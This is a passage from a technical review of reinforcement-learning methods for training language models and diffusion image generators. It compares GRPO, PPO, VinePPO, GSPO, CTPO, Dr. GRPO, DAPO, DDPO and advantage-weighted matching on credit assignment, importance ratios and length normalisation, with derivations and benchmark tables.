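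The ablations are better evidence about the framing, because they keep the total reward fixed and change only its timing. Giving the whole reward at the end resulted in 21.1%, giving it at the end of each sentence resulted in 23.8%, and giving it at each token resulted in the full 27.0%. In another variant, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the summed token rewards at the last token, so that only the ordinary reward counted towards the total, and the result was still 27.5%. This variant is potential-based shaping, where the potential is the running sum of token scores and returns to zero at the end.

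Since shaping leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged, the improvement probably comes from how PPO estimates it. With $\lambda=0.95$, a common setting, the final reward enters the advantage of a token 100 places earlier with a weight of about 0.006. Almost all of that token's credit therefore depends on the value model's estimates, a dependence that an immediate reward avoids.

A trainer may also have genuine token-level rewards, and Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShiQ* that one-step methods cannot use them individually. Their method instead treats the model's logits as estimates of future reward. In its simplest form, it learns slowly when the reward comes only at the end, because each update carries the reward back by one token, so they extended it to pass the reward across many tokens at once.

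### Does GRPO reduce to supervised fine-tuning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argued in *RL in Name Only?* that two structural assumptions reduce the commonly used token-level MDP to a one-step problem. The first is that the state is the prompt followed by the actions so far, and the second is that the trainer spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens. Together, they argued, these assumptions make generation equivalent to choosing one reply from an enormous list.

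They then simplified the GRPO objective by dropping the KL penalty, citing evidence that it has little effect, and assuming that the importance ratios stay inside the clipping range. Because every token in a reply has the same advantage, they moved the advantage outside the sum over tokens. If rewards are 0 or 1, all correct replies to a prompt share one positive advantage and all incorrect replies share one negative advantage. Maximizing the simplified objective therefore raises the log-probability of correct replies and lowers that of incorrect ones.

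This closely resembles filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly generates replies, a checker marks them as correct or incorrect, and the model trains on the marked replies. The usual version keeps only the correct replies. The paper's version also included the incorrect ones with a negative sign, and it used equal weights, whereas GRPO's weights depend on the success rate.

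The experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Each method sampled five replies per problem. These are the test accuracies, in percent, for two Qwen-2.5 models:

| Method | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
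| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct replies only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, incorrect replies only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Filtered training on both kinds of reply also came close to GRPO on larger models. On GSM8K it scored 83.7% with DeepSeekMath-7B, compared with 82.4% for GRPO and 81.9% for PPO. With Qwen3-8B it scored 91.5%, compared with 92.1% for GRPO and 91.8% for PPO.

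Filtered training matches GRPO closely on GSM8K but less closely elsewhere. With roughly 1,000 test problems, a gap of less than about four points could be chance, but GRPO led by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5B model. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500, rose from 40.8% to 49.4% after filtered training but fell to 34.0% after GRPO. GSM8K may also be too easy a test. DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct, already tuned for mathematics, started at 0.07%, which suggests that the checker was rejecting its answer format, and most methods can teach a model the right format.

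DeepSeek, the company that made GRPO prominent, had presented longer replies as a sign that its model was learning to reason. Samineni and colleagues also examined length, tracking correct and incorrect replies separately for the 1.5B model on Countdown. Under GRPO, correct replies grew only slightly, while incorrect replies first shortened and then grew substantially. The same pattern appeared in filtered training on both kinds of reply, but not in training on correct replies alone. They attribute the growth to the combination of even credit and division by reply length, and found no evidence that the longer replies showed better reasoning.

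### Partial replies still differ in value

The derivation holds under its assumptions, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Sampling from the current model, scoring the results, and adjusting log-probabilities up or down by the score is REINFORCE. Adding negative examples to supervised fine-tuning turns it into this policy-gradient method, so the two names describe one procedure. The equivalence does not establish the paper's suggestion that such training only refines abilities the model already had, because each round samples from the updated model and the changes can accumulate.

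The first assumption includes deterministic transitions, which make it possible to describe a reply as one action. A Rubik's cube solution could also count as a single choice, because the list of turns determines the position, but some positions along the way are still closer to solved than others. The second assumption, that credit is split evenly, is a separate decision by the trainer that text generation does not require.

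Suppose a model writes a four-token reply that is wrong and receives a reward of 0. The model's chance of success before each token was 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success after the token | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Per-token advantage | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| One-step advantage | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

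The second token caused most of the drop in the chance of success. The per-token advantages add up to −0.5, which is the reward minus the chance of success at the start, and *OPPO* (2026) describes the task of a token-level method as distributing exactly this total. The one-step framing instead applies the full −0.5 to every token, including two that did not lower the chance of success. The opposite error occurs in successful replies, where GRPO rewards a bad token along with the good ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) calls this "positive-credit contamination".

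As in the earlier two-token example, these errors average out over many samples, but they add variance. For token 1, the one-step advantage is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25, while the exact per-token advantage is always 0.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports signs of this averaging in real training. Tokens common to successful and failed replies receive opposing updates that cancel, while tokens more specific to successful replies gain probability. In both successful and failed replies, the tokens that training boosted had higher value than those it suppressed. GRPO can therefore learn which tokens matter even though no single update distinguishes them.

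### Estimating the value of a partial reply

The chances of success in the table aren't known in real training, so PPO estimates them with a value model, which must also be trained and is typically about the size of the language model. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, put its memory use at 112 GB, including the optimizer, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

They also checked the accuracy of the value model's predictions. They sampled 256 continuations of each partial solution to a maths problem and used the success rate as the true value. The model's prediction was within 0.05 of this rate in at most 65% of cases. When they used it to choose among five possible next steps, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Yet it explained 70 to 90% of the variance in outcomes, enough to pass a standard check.

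Findings from Chen and colleagues probably help explain why PPO gained nothing over GRPO in the experiments of Samineni and colleagues. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the predictions of PPO's value model stayed close to the average reward for the prompt, which GRPO uses without a value model. A value model that distinguishes easy problems from hard ones can explain much of the variance in outcomes while providing little information about individual steps. *TPPO* (2026) also finds that PPO's value models are poor at tracking how value changes within a reply.

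Even with a perfect value model, setting $\lambda=1$ would give the four tokens in the example −0.5, −0.5, −0.1 and −0.1, penalizing the harmless first token for the second. Only $\lambda=0$ gives the exact per-token advantages, but it relies entirely on the value model's predictions. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) nevertheless uses $\lambda=0$, and for some problems it replaces the final reward with the value model's estimate.

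VinePPO replaces the value model with sampled continuations. It splits each sampled solution into reasoning steps, generates nine continuations from the start of each step, and averages their rewards. The difference between successive averages is the advantage for every token in the step. These estimates are noisy but unbiased. For a step like token 1, which leaves the chance of success at 0.5, nine continuations would reduce the variance from 0.25 to about 0.06. A single continuation would raise the variance to 0.5, because the method subtracts one noisy estimate from another. In the experiments, accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

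This sampling makes each training iteration up to five times slower than PPO's for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. It also had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared, including GRPO and RLOO, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH. Every method trained on 64 replies per question, but VinePPO's extra continuations didn't count towards that limit, so comparing running times is fairer.

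A process reward model also gives step-level feedback by scoring the quality of each reasoning step. According to *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), such models need large-scale annotation and are vulnerable to reward hacking.

Some recent estimators avoid both extra sampling and a second network. *VIMPO* (2026) derives values from the log-ratio between the current and reference models, much as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO, and reports a consistent advantage over GRPO when rewards are noisy. Chen and colleagues reuse the replies GRPO already sampled. Their Numca method groups partial solutions that contain the same numbers and averages their final rewards. Hista, their more general method, compares hidden states, the vectors the network computes as it processes text. It averages the rewards of the partial replies with the most similar vectors, giving closer matches more weight.

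On general maths problems, Hista's estimates had a mean error of 0.145, compared with 0.208 for the group average, 0.187 for PPO's value model, and 0.160 for two fresh continuations. Some of each error comes from the reference values, which are estimated from only 20 continuations.

The gains in trained models were smaller. When Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a successor to GRPO, the average score on eight maths benchmarks rose from 53.1 to 53.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.7 to 62.2 for Qwen3-8B, but fell from 46.3 to 45.9 for Qwen3-1.7B. Adding Hista to GSPO, which optimizes each reply as a whole, lowered the average from 37.9 to 37.7. Modest gains are plausible if the group average already points the update in the right direction, because better values then mainly remove noise that a larger batch would average away.

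## Should updates be weighted per token or per reply?

GRPO mixes the per-token and per-reply framings. It gives every token in a reply the same advantage, as if the reply were one action, but computes a separate importance ratio for each token, as if each token were an action. It then divides each reply's update by the reply's length, which follows from neither framing. This division matters even when the samples come from the model being trained, whereas the choice of ratio matters only when they come from a different model.

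### Why the samples and the model differ

Generating replies is the slow part of training. Lambert puts the replies of reasoning models at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more, and waiting for the longest reply in a batch leaves most of the processors idle. Trainers therefore reuse each batch for several updates, or let some machines keep generating while others train. In both cases, the model is updated on samples from a slightly older version of itself.

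The mismatch between the sampling and training programs adds to this gap. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues split a token's importance ratio into the two sources:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{program mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

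Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability in the sampling program, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the training program computes from the same parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's probability. (All three also depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens.)

Both sources are worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. A small numerical change can send a token to different experts. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a single update to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed about 10% of the experts active for the same reply.

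To correct for the gap exactly, a trainer would weight each reply by the product of its token ratios. But Han and Hu note that for long replies this product can span several orders of magnitude, so a few replies dominate the batch average.

### GRPO's token ratios

GRPO avoids the product by using the ratio for each token separately. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the ratio for token $t$ of reply $i$, usually just the staleness part. The full objective is

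$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\big(c_{i,t}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\big)\Big],\qquad c_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big),$$

where the sums run over the $G$ replies and their tokens, $|y_i|$ is the reply's length in tokens, and $\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$ is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the band with the nearest edge of the band. For a reply with a positive advantage, a token stops receiving upward pushes once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$. With a negative advantage, it stops receiving downward pushes once its ratio is below $1-\varepsilon$. Nothing limits the ratio of a token in a bad reply that has become more likely since sampling, so such a token can get a very large downward push.

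The clipping band also affects rare and common tokens differently. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates this with $\varepsilon=0.2$. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. DAPO raises the upper margin to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2, so that unlikely tokens have more room to grow.

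Clipping also stops the gradients from summing to zero, the property that makes a baseline harmless. Han and Hu show that the group-mean baseline corrects this for reply ratios but generally not for token ratios. With token ratios, the trainer must also subtract the average weighted gradient at each position.

### GSPO's reply ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) starts from the principle that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. The reward belongs to the whole reply, so GSPO computes one ratio for the whole reply and clips the reply as a unit:

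$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},\qquad
J_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right].$$

The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a reply has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.01, the exact reply ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, while GSPO's is 1.01. The exponent keeps the weight in a manageable range for replies of any length, but $s_i$ is no longer the correct importance weight.

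The exponent also brings back the division by length. Leaving clipping aside, the two gradients are

$$\text{GRPO: }\ \frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t w_{i,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}),\qquad
\text{GSPO: }\ \frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t s_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}),$$

averaged over the group. If the model hasn't changed since sampling, all the ratios are 1 and the two methods are identical.

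Clipping makes a larger practical difference. Zheng and colleagues let GRPO's token ratios range from 0.8 to 1.27 in their experiments, but GSPO's reply ratio only from 0.9997 to 1.0004. For a 1,000-token reply, GSPO's range lets the reply's probability fall by about 26% or rise by about 49%. For a 10,000-token reply, the upper limit is a 55-fold increase. In the example with ratios of 1.01, GRPO clips nothing, while GSPO discards the whole reply if its advantage is positive.

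The experiments trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with four updates per batch. GSPO reached higher training accuracy than GRPO for the same compute, and higher scores on AIME 2024 (a maths competition with 30 problems), LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, while clipping roughly a hundred times as many tokens. Unlike GSPO, GRPO also needed Routing Replay, a workaround that makes the model reuse earlier choices of experts.

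The paper explains the result by calling GRPO's objective "ill-posed", because each token ratio rests on a single sample from its next-token distribution. This explanation is weak because importance weighting is unbiased even with one sample, and the noise averages out over the many tokens in a batch. The bias in token ratios comes instead from leaving out how likely the current model is to reach the state in which it chooses the token.

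### Token ratios as a first-order approximation

Later in 2025, much of the same team defended token ratios in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. The derivation writes each token ratio as $w_t=1+\delta_t$ and multiplies out the reply ratio:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{s<t}\delta_s\delta_t+\cdots$$

If every $\delta_t$ is small enough, the products can go, which leaves $1+\sum_t\delta_t$. The reply-level objective is the expected value of $R\prod_t w_t$ over old samples. Its gradient is then approximately

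$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t\nabla w_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t w_t\,R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],$$

because the gradient of a ratio is the ratio times the gradient of the log-probability. The right side is the policy gradient with token ratios, without clipping or division by length. Token-level training therefore does pursue the reply-level reward, as long as the two models are close.

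"Close" is a demanding condition for long replies. With 1,000 ratios of 1.01, the first-order value is $1+1000\times0.01=11$, compared with the true 21,000. The reply has 499,500 pairs of tokens, and the pair terms alone add about 50. With ratios of 1.0001, the first-order value is 1.1 and the true one 1.105, so the approximation is good. Ratios that all lie on the same side of 1 are an extreme case, since real ones fall on both sides and partly cancel. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) gives a worst-case bound on the gap between the true expected reward and the token-level objective:

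$$|J-J_{\text{token}}|\le A_{\max}T^2\bar\kappa.$$

Here $A_{\max}$ bounds the advantage, and $\bar\kappa$ is the average over positions of the largest KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position. If $\bar\kappa$ stays fixed, doubling the reply's length quadruples the bound.

Zheng and colleagues tested the approximation on another 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with 4,096 maths problems for training and 90 competition problems for evaluation. They ran the sampler at lower numerical precision than the trainer to increase the mismatch between them. With one update per batch, the policy gradient with token ratios was stable and scored highest. Removing the correction for this mismatch made training collapse quickly. Dividing by reply length kept training stable but lowered the scores, which fits the theory because the derivation contains no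 such division.

With two, four or eight updates per batch, the runs needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable. The drawback of Routing Replay is that forcing the model to reuse old experts means training a slightly different model from the one users will get. Stable runs reached similar peak scores regardless of the number of updates per batch.

These results count against the claim that token ratios are inherently unsound. The collapses that motivated GSPO probably came from large mismatches, especially in expert routing. GSPO tolerates these mismatches better because it averages over the whole reply. GSPO beat a GRPO baseline that had Routing Replay, but GRPO's standard objective lacks the correction for program mismatch that proved essential in the later experiments. Those experiments did not include GSPO, so the two papers don't show which method works better when both are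 set up well.

### Ratios between a token and a reply

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, proposed a cumulative ratio, which multiplies the token ratios from the start of the reply up to the current token:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}w_k.$$

The cumulative product of ratios through position $t$ corrects for the probability of reaching the current state as well as for the choice of token. It leaves out later ratios because they average 1 and only add noise to that token's update. When the two models are close, the full reply ratio has about $T/t$ times the variance of the cumulative one, or ten times for token 100 of 1,000.

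The proof that this estimator is unbiased assumes the correct advantage for each token. The method as implemented uses the reward of the whole reply instead, which leaves a bias. The bias appears in the two-token model from earlier, in which only AB earns a reward. The model's probabilities have moved from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.6, but the samples were drawn at the old values.

| Weight | Expected gradient, first token | Expected gradient, second token |
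|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| Token ratio | 0.105 | 0.144 |
| GSPO's ratio, before dividing by length | 0.106 | 0.142 |
| Cumulative ratio | 0.105 | 0.168 |
| Exact reply ratio | 0.126 | 0.168 |

The cumulative ratio gives the right gradient for the second token. The gradient it gives for the first token is too low, because the rewards still reflect how often the old model followed A with B.

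The cumulative ratio also drifts further from 1 as the reply goes on. A fixed clipping band of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore widened the band in proportion to $\sqrt t$ on a logarithmic scale, which kept the clipping rate at around 5 to 10% throughout. They called the whole method CTPO and compared it with GRPO and GSPO on competition maths, where the models could also run Python code. These are accuracies in percent:

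| | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of four tests | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, average of four tests | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, HMMT 2025 only | 51.5 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

CTPO scored higher on average, but GRPO beat both alternatives on one of the four tests with the larger model. When Zhang and colleagues gave CTPO a fixed clipping band, its average on the 14B model fell to 55.7, almost the same as GSPO's. For that model, CTPO's advantage over GSPO seems to come more from its clipping rule than from its ratio.

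Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, kept GSPO's geometric mean but replaced hard clipping. Their method (SSPO) passes each token ratio through a smooth function before averaging, which multiplies the token's gradient by

$$\frac{1}{1+(\log w_t/\tau)^2}.$$

With $\tau=0.5$, a token whose probability has doubled keeps about a third of its weight, whereas GRPO would give it no weight in a reply with a positive advantage. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best version scored 91.6% on GSM8K and 66.6% on MATH-500, compared with 84.5% and 64.2% for GRPO. A related method that takes the geometric mean of hard-clipped token ratios scored 88.8% and 65.0%. On AIME 2025, SSPO solved six of 30 problems and the geometric-mean method solved four.

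This is thin evidence for SSPO over GSPO, which was not part of that comparison. The replies also had at most 512 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long replies where the choice of ratio matters most. The paper has a table with GSPO and larger Qwen3 models, but its limitations section describes those results as a "calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings", so they shouldn't count as measured results.

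### How dividing by length favors long failures

All of these methods except the one in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* still divide by reply length. Suppose two wrong replies, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token receives −0.01 in the shorter reply and −0.001 in the longer one, so the longer reply gets a tenth of the penalty per token. Among correct replies, the same division favors short ones.

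This can make a model write longer even when length has no effect on the reward. Imagine that a model has already gone wrong and is equally likely to stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000. Both replies are wrong, so the true gradient on this choice is zero. The gradient of the log-probability for the logit of continuing is 0.5 if the model continues and −0.5 if it stops. With division by length, the expected update is

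$$0.5\times(-0.001)\times0.5+0.5\times(-0.01)\times(-0.5)=0.00225.$$

The update is positive, so training teaches the model to continue.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias as one reason replies get longer during training. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

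To test the explanation, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with and without the division. Replies grew in both cases as the reward rose, so the bias isn't the whole cause. But with the division, replies kept growing after the reward began to level off, and wrong answers on the test problems were substantially longer than without it. *R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Between an early GRPO checkpoint and a later one, wrong answers on GSM8K grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average while correct ones stayed at 212, though the sample was only 100 problems. Samineni and colleagues also saw incorrect replies lengthen when training included failures.

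### What to divide by instead

Liu and colleagues replaced the reply's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, and called the result Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"). They also stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. With that division, a group of 16 replies with one correct answer gets about twice the weight of a group with eight correct answers.

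DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The table compares the three rules for the two wrong replies above, assuming the group also contains two correct replies and has 2,000 tokens in total. Dr. GRPO's constant is 4,000, and its advantage is −0.5 because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Only comparisons within a row matter, since the learning rate sets the overall scale.

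| Rule | Per token, 100-token reply | Per token, 1,000-token reply | Whole 100-token reply | Whole 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: reply length | −0.01 | −0.001 | −1 | −1 |
| DAPO: tokens in the group | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Dr. GRPO: constant | −0.000125 | −0.000125 | −0.0125 | −0.125 |

GRPO gives every reply the same total weight. DAPO and Dr. GRPO give every token in a group the same weight, so longer replies count for more. DAPO's divisor depends on the sampled lengths, so a token counts for less when the replies to its prompt are long. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

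DAPO adopted its new divisor because very long replies often contained gibberish or repetition, and GRPO penalized those patterns too weakly. It added its changes one at a time to a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, raising the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 50%. The new divisor raised the score from 41% to 42%, which could easily be chance on 30 problems, but DAPO also reported steadier training and healthier growth in reply length. The biggest single gain, eight points, came from discarding prompts whose replies were all correct or all wrong. DAPO also penalizes length directly, with a deduction that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches 1 at 20,480. This penalty changes the reward itself, whereas the divisor changes only how the reward becomes an update.

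*λ-GRPO* (2025) describes the remedies of DAPO and Dr. GRPO as heuristic and instead learns the token weights during training. "Heuristic" fits DAPO better than Dr. GRPO, because Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which only rescales the policy gradient, and that gradient is a sum over a reply's tokens in both framings. But the sum lets long replies dominate a batch and can make updates noisier. Lambert observes that practitioners often choose whichever rule gives the most stable loss, and that the best choice depends on the training setup.

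## Is a generated image one action or a chain of steps?

Exact probabilities are available for a language model under either framing, but for an image generator they are practical only for single denoising steps. A method that treats the whole image as one action therefore has to approximate the image's log-probability or use a training rule that doesn't need it.

### The two mappings of 2023

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes image generation by the same diffusion model both as one action and as a chain of steps. The prompt is $c$, the finished image is $x_0$, and its reward is $r(x_0,c)$.

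| | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| State | $c$ | $(c,t,x_t)$ |
| Action | $x_0$ | $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ | $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ |
| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ | $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step, 0 before |

The total reward is the same in both columns, so the objective is too. The training methods differ.

For the one-step case, Black and colleagues used reward-weighted regression (RWR), an older technique from robot control. The model generates images and then trains on them with the ordinary denoising loss, weighting each image in proportion to $\exp(k\,r(x_0,c))$ for a constant $k$. A simpler version keeps the top tenth of the images and discards the rest. The weighting would approximately maximize the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point if the denoising loss were an exact log-probability. The loss is only a bound on the log-probability,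 and they concluded that RWR has no proper theoretical justification for diffusion models.

This was their reason for preferring the chain. They called the multi-step method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Each step draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and a preset variance $\sigma_t^2$, so its log-probability is exact:

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}.$$

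DDPO multiplies the gradient of each denoising step's log-probability by the final reward and sums the results over all steps. By Fisher's identity, this sum is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward of finished images. A second variant adds an importance ratio for each step, which allows several updates per batch. It clips the ratios to within 0.0001 of 1, a much narrower range than is usual in RL.

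The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 denoising steps, on three rewards: small JPEG file size, large JPEG file size, and a model's prediction of human beauty ratings. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than both versions of RWR on all three. DDPO collected 256 images per round and RWR collected 10,000, so DDPO also trained on images from a more recent version of the model. To check whether this explained the gap, Black and colleagues reran RWR with smaller, more frequent rounds. Shrinking the rounds raised RWR's rewards up to a point and then lowered them, and they never reached DDPO's.

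Besides the framing, the two methods differ in how they treat bad images. RWR's weights are never negative, so it can give a bad image zero weight but can't train the model away from it. DDPO subtracts each prompt's average reward, which makes below-average images less likely. A fair test of the one-step framing would also need negative weights, and that test came later.

### What a step's likelihood is fitting

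Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, went back to finished images after working out what DDPO's step likelihood actually trains the network to do. Their analysis uses flow-model notation, where time runs from 0 (the finished image) to 1 (pure noise) and a noisy image is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ standard normal noise. In pretraining, the network sees $x_t$ and has to predict the velocity $\epsilon-x_0$, at a cost of

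$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2.$$

This is equivalent to learning the score, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Simple algebra converts a velocity into a score and back.

DDPO's step log-probability is also a squared error. Raising it moves the network's predicted mean towards the image $x_s$ that the sampler drew, where $s$ is slightly smaller than $t$. Each step is therefore a regression towards a slightly less noisy image. A known result on reversing diffusions implies that an ideal sampler produces the same distribution of pairs $(x_s,x_t)$ as adding noise to finished images. Xue and colleagues use this to prove that DDPO's regression has the same solution as fitting the score to the target $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_s)$. Pretraining instead uses the clean image $x_0$, with the target $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0)$.

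Given $x_t$, both targets average to the true score, so the best possible network is the same for both. But the noisy target scatters more widely around that average. For each coordinate of the image, its variance is larger by

$$\kappa(s,t)=\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2\big(t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2\big)}.$$

The extra variance is zero when $s=0$, where the target is the clean image, and grows without limit as $s$ approaches $t$. Halfway through generation, at $t=0.5$, a sampler with 10 equal steps has $s=0.4$ and an extra variance of 3.2. With 40 steps, $s=0.475$ and the extra variance is about 18. The clean target's own variance at $t=0.5$ is at most 4 on average.

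These numbers make fine-grained samplers look worse than they are. A shorter step also gets a smaller weight in DDPO's sum, and the extra noise is independent across steps, so the total over a path stays finite.

The argument also applies to training with rewards. DDPO's gradient for a step, averaged over the paths that end in a given image, equals the clean-target gradient times the image's advantage, up to a positive factor that depends on $t$. This follows from Fisher's identity, which is usable here because, for an ideal model, adding fresh noise to an image samples from exactly the paths that lead to it. The proof assumes that the model's denoising perfectly reverses the noising and that the sampler makes no discretization error, conditions that real models meet only approximately.

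### Advantage-weighted matching

The resulting method, AWM, has the prompt as its state and the finished image as its action. It generates a group of images for each prompt, computes their advantages $A$, adds fresh noise to the finished images, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,w(t)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\big]$$

plus a KL penalty. An image with a positive advantage pulls the network's predictions towards itself, as a training image would, and an image with a negative advantage pushes them away. With the weight $w(t)=(1-t)/t$, the squared error gives the ELBO. Xue and colleagues used $w(t)=t$ because it worked better, which means that AWM doesn't follow the gradient of the bound exactly.

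A pretraining experiment tested the variance claim on two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, by comparing models trained on clean targets with otherwise identical models trained on noisy ones. The noisy-target models learned in the right direction but took substantially longer to reach a given quality, measured by how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. The experiment used no reward, so it confirms the effect for imitation but leaves open how much it matters in RL, where differences in reward add further noise.

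The RL comparison was with Flow-GRPO, which applies DDPO's chain of steps to flow models using an SDE sampler. The models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. The rewards were the accuracy of text rendered in the image and PickScore, a model of human preferences.

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO: score, GPU hours | AWM: score, GPU hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, text | 0.89, 415.9 | 0.92, 21.8 | 19.1× |
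| Stable Diffusion, PickScore | 23.01, 956.1 | 23.11, 27.6 | 34.7× |
| FLUX, text | 0.95, 343.6 | 0.95, 40.3 | 8.5× |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08, 339.2 | 23.08, 49.8 | 6.8× |

On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the right objects, counts, colors and positions, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 and then reached 0.985. The speedup is listed as 16.5× in the results table but 8× in the caption of the paper's opening figure.

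These speedups come from comparing whole training recipes, so the cleaner target probably explains only part of them. AWM also trained without classifier-free guidance, a technique that runs the network once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. Guidance improves images but doubles the computation in each step. AWM could also use a more advanced sampler, since it doesn't require the probabilities of individual steps.

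### A loss without a likelihood

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, trained on finished images without estimating a likelihood at all. (This is a different team from the one that developed GSPO.) They convert each image's reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability that the image is a good one. An average image for its prompt gets 0.5. The method then defines two velocities from the model that generated the images, $v_{\text{old}}$, and the model in training, $v_\theta$:

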